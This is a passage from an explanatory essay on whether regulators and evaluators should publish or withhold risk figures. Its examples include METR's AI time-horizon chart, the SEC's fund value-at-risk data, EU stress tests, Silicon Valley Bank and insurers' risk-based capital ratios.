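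In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Naam compared METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam argued that extrapolations from the chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the chart therefore misleads people about current capabilities. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of the work inside those companies. Naam's comparison is good evidence against using the chart to predict performance at work, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

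### Do labels and better design help?

The usual reply to worries about misreading is that publishers should add context instead of withholding the number. METR has added extensive context to its chart, including error bars, answers to common questions and, in May 2026, a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its staff have also corrected the press. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph".

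Only some of this context reaches readers. In May 2026, the Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeated METR's warning about noise and correctly explained that the 16 hours were human time, but it also called the result an "autonomy record" and described the tasks as "real-world". In November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* was still describing the original chart as often misinterpreted. These examples show that people still misread the figures after the corrections, but not how often, or whether they would have misread them more without the corrections.

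METR has also changed the test itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Readers can learn more about the limits of the software tasks from a result like this than from another caveat.

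The European surveys provide stronger evidence because London Economics randomly assigned the designs. Replacing separate scales with the seven-point scale raised the share of correct answers about a single product's risk by 16 percentage points. Simpler designs generally worked better, although some focus group participants wanted more detail. London Economics warned that people sometimes prefer a design they understand poorly, so asking investors what they prefer doesn't replace testing what they understand.

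Written caveats were less successful. Only 29% of participants realised that a product's actual costs might differ from the figures on the screen, although this was in the accompanying text. Another question concerned a product whose description stated that investors could cash in "at a fair market price at any time". Only 15% of those who saw it correctly answered that leaving early would bring no additional losses or costs, and London Economics thought the wording had probably misled the rest.

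People may still choose sensibly without understanding every number. The European Commission's *Consumer testing study* compared ten ways of presenting possible and past returns to more than 7,500 people in five countries. According to the European Supervisory Authorities (2020), the EU's three financial regulators, participants generally made good investment decisions whichever table of possible returns they saw. This weakens the case for secrecy, since the harm the SEC fears comes from bad decisions. But the study did not test the risk scale, and its participants were not choosing during a crisis.

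The UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), concluded in its *Review of how well pre-sale investment disclosure documents work for consumers* that many people struggle with the jargon in UCITS and PRIIPs documents. From 8 June 2027, new rules will give firms more freedom over how they present information, with standard requirements for costs, risk and return, and past performance. The consumer tests that the FCA (2025) published with the rules were about costs.

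Labels are less effective at preventing false comparisons than other misreadings. A note that funds' VaR models differ may stop an investor from assuming that a fund with a VaR of 9% is safer than one with a VaR of 12%, but the investor would still need a common calculation to know which is riskier. The EU prescribes one for its risk scores, while the SEC lets each fund choose its own model. A standard formula would make published VaRs more comparable, but it would describe some funds' risks less accurately than their own models do.

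None of these studies directly tests the SEC's claim about VaR. London Economics compared several ways of showing risk but had no group that saw no risk score, so its results don't show whether the people who misread the scale would have judged the products better or worse without it. An investor who can't see a fund's VaR may rely on its name or last year's return. A direct test would show some investors a fund's VaR and others only its holdings and past returns, then compare their choices. No such experiment seems to exist for VaR, or for AI measures such as hallucination rates, time horizons and scores from dangerous-capability evaluations.

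## Can outsiders calculate a withheld risk figure from published data?

The SEC withholds funds' value at risk (VaR) partly because it thinks experts can estimate the figure from published holdings. They can do this well for some funds and badly for others. A fund calculates VaR with a formula, R = f(x, θ), where x is the fund's positions and θ is a few parameters, such as how much each asset's price tends to move in a day. An outsider who has the formula and every input for the right date will get the same number as the fund.

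An outsider who lacks an input has to guess it, so the error in the result is roughly the error in the guess multiplied by the result's sensitivity to that input: ΔR ≈ (∂f/∂x) × Δx. A regulator could therefore withhold dozens of details and still fail to keep the result secret if those details barely affect it or are easy to guess. But withholding just the size of one large futures position might make any estimate useless.

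The accuracy an outsider needs depends on the question. Suppose an estimate of a fund's VaR ratio could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. An estimate of 110% would still show that the fund was well within its 200% limit, but an estimate of 190% would not establish whether it was under the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a fund has $100 million in net assets. It holds $80 million of shares in the same proportions as a market index, $20 million in cash, and index futures with a notional value of $60 million, so the futures gain or lose as much as $60 million invested in the index would. The futures require only a small deposit, so the fund can have $140 million of exposure to the index with $100 million of its shareholders' money. Suppose also that the index's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) is 1%.

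The SEC's standard is 99% confidence over 20 trading days. If each day's return is independent of the last, volatility grows with the square root of time, so over 20 days it is 1% × √20, or about 4.5%. In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. With a mean return of zero, the VaR of the index is:

1% × √20 × 2.33 ≈ 10.4%

The fund gains or loses 1.4 times as much as the index, so its VaR is 1.4 × 10.4%, or about 14.6% of net assets. That is 140% of the index's VaR, which is below the 200% limit.

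The assumptions are convenient but unrealistic. Markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, and volatile days tend to cluster. The volatility estimate also depends on which years of data the outsider uses, and the VaR changes in proportion to it.

| Assumed daily volatility | Index VaR | Fund VaR | VaR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7.3% | 10.2% | 140% |
| 1.0% | 10.4% | 14.6% | 140% |
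| 1.5% | 15.6% | 21.9% | 140% |

The ratio stays the same because volatility appears in both VaRs and cancels out. For a fund this simple, an outsider can therefore check the 200% limit without choosing a volatility. The SEC makes the check easier by publishing the name of the fund's reference index. The choice of volatility matters much more for funds subject to the cap of 20% of net assets. In the table, this fund would meet that cap in the first two rows and break it in the third.

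Outsiders can also use a fund's returns, since mutual funds publish the value of a share every business day. If this fund's shares repeatedly lose about 1.4% when the index loses 1%, an outsider can infer its exposure within weeks, long before the holdings appear.

Outsiders can also use Form N-PORT to roughly estimate a fund's derivatives exposure in the two months of each quarter that the SEC keeps confidential. The public report for the third month gives the fund's gains and losses on derivatives for each of the preceding three months, and the SEC does not list these among its confidential items. If a fund made $1.2 million on index futures in a month when the index rose by 2%, its average exposure through futures was probably about $60 million. This could reveal that a fund added futures in April and removed them before the end of June, because its derivatives gains or losses for April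 and May might look too large for the positions it reported in June. The estimate is less reliable if the index barely moved or the fund traded back and forth within the month. The SEC's 2026 proposal would remove the breakdown of these gains and losses by type of contract, such as futures or options, but keep the totals for shares, interest rates and other asset categories.

### What the SEC leaves out

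The August 2022 version of Form N-PORT lists the items that the SEC does not intend to publish for any identifiable fund. The 2026 proposal would keep every item except the deltas of convertible bonds, which funds would no longer report. Some of these items matter much more than others for estimating VaR.

| Confidential item | Effect on an outsider's estimate of VaR |
|---|---|
| Holdings for the first two months of each quarter | Large for a fund that trades derivatives often, small for one that rarely trades |
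| VaR, VaR ratio and backtesting exceptions | These are the results, so outsiders cannot check their estimates against them |
| Derivatives exposure of light users | Small: outsiders can add up most of it from the holdings |
| Option deltas | Moderate: outsiders can calculate them approximately |
| Miscellaneous securities | Usually small: no more than 5% of the fund's investments |
| Country of risk and economic exposure | Usually small: outsiders can often look it up |
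| Liquidity classifications, the fund's minimum of highly liquid assets, and assets pledged for derivatives | None on VaR, though they matter for judging whether a fund could meet withdrawals |
| Explanatory notes on any of these | Varies from fund to fund |

Gaps between the dates of published holdings can cause the largest errors. If the fund in the example bought another $50 million of futures the day after its quarter ended, its VaR ratio would rise to 190%, while its latest published holdings would still imply 140%. According to the SEC, a position opened just after the end of a quarter can remain unpublished for about five months.

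The delay is much shorter for some funds. At the end of 2024, 3,439 exchange-traded funds with $7.33 trillion in assets had to post their full holdings on their websites every business day. Outside experts can estimate the VaR of these funds almost as soon as the funds themselves can. Many mutual funds also voluntarily publish monthly holdings on their websites or through data vendors that usually charge a fee.

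Quarter-end holdings may also be unrepresentative. The SEC cites one study suggesting that quarterly disclosure leads funds to change how they trade before a reporting date to hide their intentions. Another suggests that more frequent disclosure encourages less skilled managers to rearrange their portfolios around those dates to disguise poor performance. Comparing funds is also difficult because each reports by its own financial year. Based on the SEC's figures, only about half of funds have quarters that end in March, June, September and December. An outsider may have to compare one fund's March holdings with another's April holdings, even if markets moved sharply in between.

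Options cause a different kind of error. Suppose the fund replaces its futures by selling put options on $60 million of the index. It must pay the buyer if the index is more than 5% below today's level in 20 trading days. With 1% daily volatility and the standard Black-Scholes formula, each option has a delta of about 0.12, so a small fall in the index costs the fund about 12% as much as if it owned the shares. An outsider who applied that delta to a 10.4% fall would estimate a loss of $0.8 million on the options. The real loss would be about $3.1 million, because the options become more sensitive as the index falls. With the $80 million of shares included, the delta method gives a VaR of about 9.1% of net assets, and a full recalculation gives about 11.4%.

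Publishing the delta would not have prevented this mistake. Avoiding it requires calculating what each option would be worth after the fall, using its exercise price and expiry date. Outsiders can do this for standard options, but it is harder for privately negotiated contracts with unusual terms. Even for standard options, the calculation is laborious using Form N-PORT, because the form gives an option's exercise price instead of its notional value. In 2026 the SEC asked whether to change this.

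The miscellaneous securities are a smaller obstacle. Funds may keep these positions secret for up to a year, usually while they are still buying. If the fund in the example moved $5 million of its cash into hidden shares that were twice as volatile as the index and always moved with it, its VaR would rise from 14.6% to about 15.6%.

### Europe's 2010 stress test

Bank analysts have had more practice at this kind of calculation, and in July 2010 European regulators gave them the data for it. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which coordinated the EU's bank regulators, published the results of a stress test of 91 banks. The test covered losses on loans and investments, including government bonds, according to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). To pass, a bank needed Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' money, of at least 6% of its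 risk-weighted assets at the end of the imagined crisis. Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* reported that the banks' combined Tier 1 ratio fell only from 10.3% to 9.2%. The seven that failed needed €3.5 billion between them, a small sum for Europe during a debt crisis.

The scenario cut the value of five-year Greek government bonds by 23.1%, Portuguese bonds by 14.1% and Spanish bonds by 12.0%. But as ForexLive pointed out, the test applied these cuts, or "haircuts", only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which holds those it might soon sell. Bonds in the banking book, which holds those it plans to keep, did not lose value because the scenario ruled out a government default. Later that year, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2010) calculated that 81% of the government debt that banks had disclosed was in their banking books.

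Outsiders could rerun this part of the test because CEBS had published each bank's government debt holdings, split between its trading and banking books. VoxEU's *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures* listed holdings of Greek, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and other debt as a percentage of banks' capital, and noted that readers could multiply these figures by any haircut they thought likely.

Suppose a bank ends the official test with €7.5 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 7.5%. It owns €4 billion of five-year Greek bonds, 19% of them in its trading book. Ignoring tax, its result changes as follows.

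| Haircut on Greek bonds | Loss on the bonds | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 23.1%, trading book only (official) | €0.2 billion | 7.5% |
| 23.1%, both books | €0.9 billion | 6.8% |
| 50%, both books | €2.0 billion | 5.7%, a fail |

Critics noticed the omission at once. The Rational Walk's *European Banking Stress Test Features Mild ‘Adverse Scenario’* (2010), a blog post from the day of the results, noted that the test did not explicitly allow for a default. In *Europe's Banks Sail Through Stress Test*, analysts at the research firm Morningstar called this the most glaring problem and pointed out that Greek government bonds made up about 17% of National Bank of Greece's assets. In September, a news report reposted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor described a fall in bank shares after *The Wall Street Journal* questioned the test. The critics' harsher assumptions proved closer to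 the truth in March 2012, when private investors gave up 53.5% of the face value of their Greek bonds.

The July 2010 disclosure of which countries' debt each bank held clearly improved outsiders' estimates. Analysts had tried to estimate banks' potential losses when Greek and other bond prices fell that May, but the ECB found that they had relied heavily on assumptions about those holdings.

Outsiders still had to trust the figures. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some large banks had understated their holdings of risky government debt. CEBS replied that it had issued common guidance, under which banks could subtract bets against a country's bonds from the bonds in their trading books. Two people applying the same haircut could therefore calculate different losses for a bank if they measured its holdings differently.

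The published data also covered only one type of risk. Two large Irish banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed the test in July, but Ireland needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks' heavy losses on property loans. Someone who reran the test with a harsher haircut on government bonds would have missed the property losses. They would have needed detailed loan data to find them, and regulators had not published it.

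### Estimates from market prices

Another approach is to ignore the regulator's inputs and use a different formula that needs only public data. SRISK, a measure developed by economists at New York University, estimates how much capital a bank would have to raise in a crisis to get back to a target level. The university updates it every week on a public website. For a bank with debts D and a stock market value W, the formula is:

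SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W

Here k is the target ratio of capital to total assets, often 8%. LRMES, or long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the expected percentage fall in the bank's share price in a crisis, such as a 40% drop in the world's stock markets over six months. Economists estimate it from how the bank's shares have moved with the market.

If a bank has debts of $95 billion and a market value of $5 billion, and its shares would lose half their value in a crisis, its SRISK is 0.08 × 95 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 5, or $5.3 billion. After the crash its shares would be worth $2.5 billion, but it would need $7.8 billion of capital to support its $97.5 billion of assets.

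*Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2013) compared this method with official stress tests in the United States and Europe. The two approaches gave similar estimates of banks' losses, and both were related to the losses banks later suffered. But banks needed much less capital under the official tests, and the economists concluded that this amount proved inadequate.

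The disagreement came mainly from regulators' risk weights. For example, European banks could at the time give many government bonds a weight of zero and hold no capital against them. In a later version of the paper, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014) found that the official tests and the market-based method ranked banks quite differently when the official shortfalls were measured relative to risk-weighted assets, but more similarly when required capital depended on total assets. In the 2011 European test, the rank correlation between regulators' risk weights and those implied by market prices was −0.24, so banks with lower regulatory risk weights tended to have slightly higher market-implied ones.

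Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, was the most embarrassing example. *A closer look at Dexia* explains that it came 12th out of 90 banks in the 2011 test, with a capital ratio more than twice the 5% pass mark. Yet anyone could have calculated from its accounts that its equity was only about 1.9% of its total assets. That figure was a better warning than the official result, as Dexia needed a government rescue less than three months after the results came out.

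SRISK is less useful for learning what a regulator knows. It does not reproduce the official calculation, so a gap between the two figures could mean that the regulator was too lenient or that investors were too frightened. It also relies on share prices, which already reflect what investors believe about a bank, so a trader is unlikely to gain much advantage from it. A depositor or journalist could still use it to see how worried investors are without analysing the bank's accounts.

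### Silicon Valley Bank

Outsiders needed even less mathematics to find the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies. The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their prices fell as rates rose in 2022. It classified most of them as "held to maturity". Under US accounting rules, a fall in such bonds' market price does not reduce a bank's reported capital, but the bank must state their market value.

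At the end of 2022, the bank's balance sheet listed these bonds at $91.3 billion and gave their market value as $76.2 billion. The difference, an unrealised loss of about $15 billion, was almost as large as the bank's equity of about $16 billion. The loss had been slightly larger at the end of September, so anyone could have found it in the report the bank filed in November.

A few outsiders did the calculation. The investor William Martin, who was betting against the bank's shares, described the problem on Twitter on 18 January 2023. Byrne Hobart wrote about it in the financial newsletter *The Diff* on 23 February. Most depositors left their money in the bank until 8 March, when it announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

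Depositors may have understood the accounts even though they responded slowly. A bank that can keep its bonds until they mature will get its money back, so the unrealised loss was dangerous only if enough depositors left to force a sale. Published data also showed that more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the federal insurance limit. Outsiders could therefore work out that the bank was vulnerable to a run, but they could not calculate when depositors would lose confidence.

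Within days of the failure, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated similar losses for more than 4,800 US banks. They took each bank's bonds and loans from its regulatory filings, grouped them by maturity, and reduced their value in line with the fall in market prices of similar assets. They found that US banks' assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than their accounts stated, and that the average bank's assets had lost about 10% of their value.

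One bank in ten had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only one in a hundred relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Jiang and colleagues estimated that if half of all uninsured depositors withdrew their money, almost 190 banks might not have enough left to repay insured depositors in full.

These estimates left out the fact that when interest rates rise, a bank earns more from depositors who accept low interest. The bank loses that benefit if the depositors leave, so the estimates are more useful for judging what would happen in a run than for valuing a bank whose customers stay. The inputs were available before the failure, but no one had both the time and the motive to do the calculation for every bank and publish it.

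### Who gains when only experts can do the calculation?

If experts can estimate a figure that the regulator withholds, secrecy mainly keeps it from ordinary investors. Defenders of secrecy could reply that this doesn't harm those investors, who still have the fund's holdings, past returns and description of its risks. They could add that it spares investors a number that is harder to understand than the European risk scale, which some people misread.

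In some markets, experts' trades also protect people who know less. Someone who buys a bank's shares pays a price that reflects at least some of what analysts have worked out about its risks. This protection is imperfect, as the losses of Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders showed, and it hardly exists for mutual funds. Investors buy and sell mutual fund shares at net asset value, the value of the fund's assets divided by the number of shares. That price does not fall when experts decide a fund has become riskier, so a novice pays the same whether the fund's VaR is 5% or 15%.

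An expert cannot sell overpriced mutual fund shares to a novice, because both deal with the fund at the same price. The novice can still lose out by taking more risk than intended, in a fund that an expert would have avoided after roughly estimating its VaR. The novice can also lose out by staying in a fund after experts have left and sharing the cost of any hasty asset sales.

In its 2026 proposal, the SEC accepts that some investors may see a fund's holdings before the quarterly report appears, and that more frequent publication would reduce this imbalance. But it says it has received little evidence about whether investors would use monthly holdings to monitor their funds.

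There is better evidence that professionals trade on the inputs. Studies reviewed by the SEC claim that traders can earn excess returns by using a fund's holdings and expected withdrawals to predict what it will have to sell, and selling first. Others suggest that "copycat" funds can profit by imitating published portfolios without paying for the research behind them. One study found that disclosure makes the underlying shares easier to trade but reduces the returns of well-informed funds.

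None of this shows that anyone trades on a recomputed VaR. A trader who wants to sell ahead of a fund needs to know which shares it owns and how many. The fund's overall VaR would add little, so withholding it does almost nothing to stop this kind of trading. Martin's bet against Silicon Valley Bank is a clearer example of trading on a recomputed risk figure, but he also shared the calculation with his Twitter followers.

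Experts' advantage over novices depends on how much the calculation costs. They have no advantage if nobody outside the fund can estimate its VaR, or if a good estimate is free to everyone, as SRISK is. Their advantage is greatest when the inputs are public but calculating the figure takes expensive data and software, as it does for a fund with hundreds of options.

The SEC could narrow the gap without publishing funds' own VaRs by running one standard model on each fund's quarter-end holdings and publishing the result with the holdings. Experts would learn almost nothing they could not already calculate, and funds would not have to reveal their own models. Using the same model for every fund would make the figures easier to compare but somewhat less accurate. The main remaining argument for secrecy would be that ordinary investors might misread the number.

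## Why did US insurance regulators try to restrict a ratio that anyone can calculate?

Outsiders can calculate an insurer's risk-based capital (RBC) ratio from its public annual statement, which lists the insurer's adjusted capital and its authorised control level, below which regulators may take over the company. But state laws based on an NAIC model act bar insurers from publicising their RBC levels, and in April 2024 an NAIC task force proposed to state explicitly that the ban covers earnings releases and webcasts.

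The regulators wanted to stop people from using the ratio to rank insurers because they think it is a poor way to compare them. Some also wanted to remove the two numbers from the annual statement, which would have made the ratio much harder to calculate. The proposal did not go that far, but many opponents expected that to be the next step.

### The ratio and its action levels

The NAIC's formula adds up a capital charge for each type of risk, then reduces the total because the risks are unlikely to cause losses all at once. The authorised control level is half the result. If an insurer's charges come to $300 million after the reduction, its control level is $150 million. With $900 million of adjusted capital, its ratio is 900 / 150, or 600%.

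Regulators start to intervene when an insurer's ratio falls below 200%, the level at which its capital equals the full amount from the formula. An NAIC staff member explained the thresholds at an October 2023 meeting, according to notes in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Capital Adequacy (E) Task Force* (2025), a packet of papers on the proposal.

| Action level | RBC ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
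| Company action level | 150% to 200% | The insurer must give its regulator a plan to raise capital or reduce risk |
| Regulatory action level | 100% to 150% | The regulator takes a more direct part in the plan |
| Authorised control level | 70% to 100% | The regulator may take control of the insurer |
| Mandatory control level | 70% or below | The regulator must take control |

An insurer with a ratio between 200% and 300% can also reach the company action level if it fails a further test, as a life insurer might if its capital cushion is shrinking. But more than 98% of insurers are above 200%, according to the NAIC's staff, so the ratio triggers no action for most of them.

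The arithmetic can also mislead people who compare insurers. Companies often quote investors a ratio based on the company action level, which is twice the authorised control level. The insurer in the example could accurately report either 600% of the authorised control level or 300% of the company action level.

### A public number that insurers may not advertise

The Rhode Island Legislature's *Risk-Based Capital (RBC) for Insurers Act* contains a typical version of the ban. It prohibits insurers, agents, brokers and anyone else in the insurance business from making statements about RBC levels in any medium, from posters to television. Legislators declared that such statements "would be misleading". They also barred the state's insurance commissioner from using RBC reports to set premiums. The ban does not apply to journalists, investors or consumer groups, so a newspaper can still publish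 the ratios.

This arrangement began as a compromise. Todd Sells of the NAIC recalled in 2023 that the people who developed the formula had meant to keep all the results confidential. Shortly before the formula was adopted, they gave in to political pressure and arguments from the industry, and agreed to publish the two numbers so that people could see whether an insurer was weak. They did not publish the ratio because they feared people would use it to rank insurers, although anyone could calculate it by dividing one number by the other.

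The ban can still be useful. Few people buying an annuity will look up an insurer's annual statement, but an agent who earns a commission has a motive to tell them that an insurer with a 600% ratio is safer than one with a 400% ratio. The ban restricts the people most likely to misuse the ratio, while leaving it available to anyone who looks for it.

That reasoning applies less well to earnings calls, where the listeners are mostly analysts who can calculate the ratio themselves. Many listed insurers have discussed their ratios with investors for years. The law firm Debevoise explained in *Risky Business* (2024) that they did so partly because the numbers were already in the annual statement.

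### Why a higher ratio may not mean a stronger insurer

Mike Yanacheak, chief actuary at Iowa's insurance regulator, gave a simple example on a public call in October 2025 (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators hear pushback on proposal to hide RBC data*). Two insurers are identical, but one adds to its reserves, the money it sets aside for future claims, to be more cautious. Reserves count as a liability, so its capital falls. If both start with $900 million of capital and a control level of $150 million, and the cautious one adds $150 million to its reserves, the ratios are as follows, ignoring tax.

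| | Adjusted capital | Control level | RBC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer that leaves its reserves alone | $900 million | $150 million | 600% |
| Insurer that adds to its reserves | $750 million | $150 million | 500% |

The two insurers own the same assets and owe their customers the same benefits, so the one with the lower ratio is no weaker than the other. Regulators would rather encourage that insurer's caution than have investors punish it.

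In this example, the ratio alone doesn't show why the insurer added to its reserves. If it did so because claims were getting worse, the fall to 500% would be a real warning. The same distortion occurs near the thresholds. An insurer with $330 million of capital and a control level of $150 million has a ratio of 220%. If it cautiously adds $45 million to its reserves, its ratio falls to 190% and it must file a plan, although it is no weaker than before. Regulators can accept this because they examine the insurer's finances before deciding what to do. Ed Toy, a consultant who helped with the proposal, compared the ratio to a tripwire.

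A dividend, a reinsurance deal or a revision of the formula can also change the ratio. In August 2026, for example, the NAIC approved new charges for life insurers' collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of company loans. If new charges raised the control level in the example from $150 million to $165 million, the insurer's ratio would fall from 600% to 545% without any change in its business.

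Regulators also worried about incentives, as the SEC had with funds' liquidity figures. Rachel Hemphill of the Texas regulator, who led the group that drafted the proposal, feared that companies in no danger of intervention would manage their ratio instead of their business. Toy knew of derivatives contracts that the other party would end if an insurer's ratio fell below 200%. Losing such a contract could leave an insurer without its protection against market losses just when its regulator was trying to repair its finances.

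These concerns are reasonable, but they are mostly about how companies and professional investors use the ratio. The regulators had less evidence that it confused the public. When a representative of property insurers asked where regulators were seeing the ratio used for rankings, Tom Botsko of the Ohio regulator replied that investment firms were struggling to sell insurers products that would lower their ratios. His answer shows that insurers watch their own ratios, not that customers misread them. On the 2025 call, Scott Harrison, a former regulator who heads a life insurers' group, could not think of a time when anyone had misunderstood what a company's ratio meant.

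### What the 2024 proposal would have done

The proposal, numbered 2024-16-CA, would have changed the preamble to the instructions for calculating RBC. The preamble explains the system's purpose but is not a statute, and it already repeated the model act's ban on publicity. The task force proposed to add that the ban included "press releases, earnings releases, webcast materials, or any other earnings presentations or webcasts". It also proposed to add that an insurer with a ratio of 600% was not necessarily stronger than one with 400%, and that any use of RBC other than finding weak insurers was inappropriate.

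The proposal did not change the annual statement, although the group that drafted it had discussed doing so. In January 2024 Hemphill suggested removing adjusted capital and the control level from the statement's five-year summary, and regulators from Connecticut, Iowa and Washington supported sending the idea to a more senior group. Kevin Clark of the Iowa regulator had already doubted that companies would change their behaviour unless the ratio became completely non-public.

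Removing the numbers would have had a much larger effect than restricting what insurers say about them. An industry member of the group thought the control level would be harder than adjusted capital to derive from other disclosures. The NAIC publishes the formula, but some of the company data it uses is confidential, so outsiders would have had to estimate the ratio, as they now estimate a fund's value at risk.

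### The objections and the regulators' replies

Trade groups and consumer advocates both opposed the proposal. The main opponents were the American Council of Life Insurers, the American Academy of Actuaries, the insurer Transamerica with its parent Aegon, and several consumer representatives. The industry was not unanimous, as New York Life's representative had praised an earlier draft for emphasising the ratio's limits. AHIP, which represents health insurers, supported restrictions on marketing and comparisons but wanted insurers to remain free to discuss RBC in earnings presentations.

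The life insurers' council pointed out that US accounting rules require insurers to disclose how much capital they need to satisfy regulators, if the amount is significant compared with the capital they have. According to the council, the SEC had told companies that saying they were above the minimum was not enough. The proposal made an exception for disclosures required by the NAIC's model acts, but not for those required by accounting rules. Debevoise noted that the proposal did not expressly ban the figures from financial statements. But an insurer might have had to publish a number in its annual report and then refuse to discuss it on an earnings call.

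Secrecy would also have put the United States at odds with other countries. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards, expects insurers to disclose the capital they have to cover regulatory requirements. The council listed the European Union, the UK, Japan, Canada and Switzerland among the jurisdictions that require some disclosure of solvency. The timing was awkward because the NAIC had set up a task force in February 2025 partly to promote the strengths of RBC abroad. Transamerica added that if regulators called the ratio unreliable for strong insurers, people might doubt that it justified action against weak ones.

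Several opponents predicted that investors would turn to worse substitutes. The council expected companies to invent their own measures, which would be less uniform than the NAIC's. Brendan Bridgeland of the Center for Insurance Research, a consumer group, said that the rating agency AM Best had a measure that seemed to give similar results, but that the agency charged tens of thousands of dollars for access to its data. Toy had told regulators that rating agencies already relied on their own models and paid attention to the NAIC's ratio mainly when it was close to an action level. This suggests that secrecy would have hurt consumers more than professionals, because the NAIC's ratio was the only version consumers could afford.

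Bridgeland also described a use of the figures that did not involve ranking. When an insurer asks its policyholders to approve a merger or a conversion into a shareholder-owned company, it often says that it needs more capital. The five-year summary lets policyholders check whether the insurer's capital has been falling relative to its requirements. Regulators answered that a trend can mislead too, since dividends or formula changes can move the ratio. But policyholders who can see a fall still have a reason to ask the company to explain it.

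Peter Gould, a retired annuity owner from Indiana, wanted the NAIC to put the ratios on its consumer website so that people would not have to search through annual statements. He cited an insurer whose ratio had gone from 600% to minus 20,000% in a single year. If he is right, the drop gives consumers a good reason to keep checking the ratio, but it also supports the regulators' view that a ratio of 600% is a poor guarantee of safety.

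Hemphill replied that usefulness alone does not justify disclosure, because regulators receive other confidential filings that outsiders would also find useful. Clark objected that regulators wanted to discourage people from using the ratio to make investment decisions. Steve Drutz of the Washington regulator thought that misuse of the ratio could be as disruptive as losing it. The regulators also promised to keep publishing industry-wide statistics, but these would not help someone choosing between two insurers.

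The opponents had the stronger argument about the annual statement. Insurers had published the two numbers for about 30 years, so the regulators could have looked for cases where publication had caused serious harm. Their meeting notes record complaints about gaming and rigid contracts, but no run on an insurer caused by the figures. The regulators had a stronger case against sales comparisons, which state laws already banned.

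### What the NAIC adopted in 2026

The task force postponed its decision in June 2024 after the first round of comments, then reopened the proposal in 2025. By the following spring, regulators had written a new draft with many of the life insurers' edits. Two task forces adopted a revised version unanimously on 18 June 2026. Minutes in the NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Model Governance (EX) Task Force* (2026) record support from the life insurers' council, the Academy of Actuaries, reinsurers and consumer representatives. The NAIC's Financial Condition Committee approved the text on 8 July, and the full membership approved it unanimously on 14 August, according to the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

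The final text, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble*, differs from the 2024 proposal on most of the disputed points.

| Subject | 2024 proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings releases and webcasts | Expressly banned | Not mentioned |
| Comparing two insurers' ratios | "neither useful nor appropriate" | "may not be meaningful" |
| Insurers with ratios of 600% and 400% | Used as an example | Example dropped |
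| Uses other than finding weak insurers | Inappropriate | Possible, but the ratio may be of limited use for insurers far above the thresholds |
| Telling investors the ratio | Banned | Allowed where state law permits, preferably with an explanation |

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes* (2026), noted that the NAIC had left out language that would have discouraged insurers from making their ratios public. Another firm, HSF Kramer (2026), described the change as a relaxation of the ban. The adopted text still states that the ratios "were not developed or intended for any other use", although HSF Kramer reported that the NAIC had deleted the statement that RBC was developed only for regulators' needs.

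The preamble cannot relax the ban, because the ban is in state law. The drafters acknowledged that some states go further than the model act, citing the District of Columbia, which prohibits insurers from making almost any statement about their adjusted capital or figures derived from it. Whether an insurer may mention its ratio on an earnings call therefore still depends on the state.

### Explanations instead of secrecy

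The life insurers' council had suggested in May 2024 that insurers could publish a disclaimer with the ratio, and the NAIC eventually chose a weak version of this idea. Under the preamble it adopted, insurers that disclose RBC information for non-regulatory purposes "should, as applicable" also explain that RBC is a regulatory tool with limitations. Each insurer decides what to include, and the preamble creates no independent duty to disclose anything.

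The drafters considered "must" but settled on "should" because they doubted that a preamble would give regulators the authority to punish an insurer that ignored it. Changing the model act would have been slow, and states might not have adopted the change. The drafters also discussed what an executive should be able to say on an earnings call. Reporting a ratio of 440% and its distance from the regulatory threshold seemed factual, but calling it "significantly above our 400% target" added a judgement. They decided to give no guidance on this for now.

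A standard disclaimer may do little, since most people in the European tests of investment documents overlooked a written caveat about costs. A specific explanation would probably help more. The cautious insurer in the example could say that its ratio fell from 600% to 500% because it added $150 million to its reserves, and explain why it added that money. This would address the problem Yanacheak described, but the preamble does not require it.

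The two numbers remain in the annual statement, but the detailed RBC report behind them stays confidential, as does any plan an insurer files after crossing an action level. The Academy of Actuaries had objected to an earlier draft that said regulators kept "some elements of the calculation confidential", because someone might later use those words to justify hiding the formula. The final text distinguishes the public methods from each company's confidential calculations.

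The NAIC's *Joint Call of the Risk-Based Capital Model Governance (EX) Task Force* (2026) gives the drafters' two reasons for keeping the calculations confidential. Detailed figures might reveal a company's private business activities, and preparing them for publication would cost money. Neither reason depends on whether the public would misread the figures.

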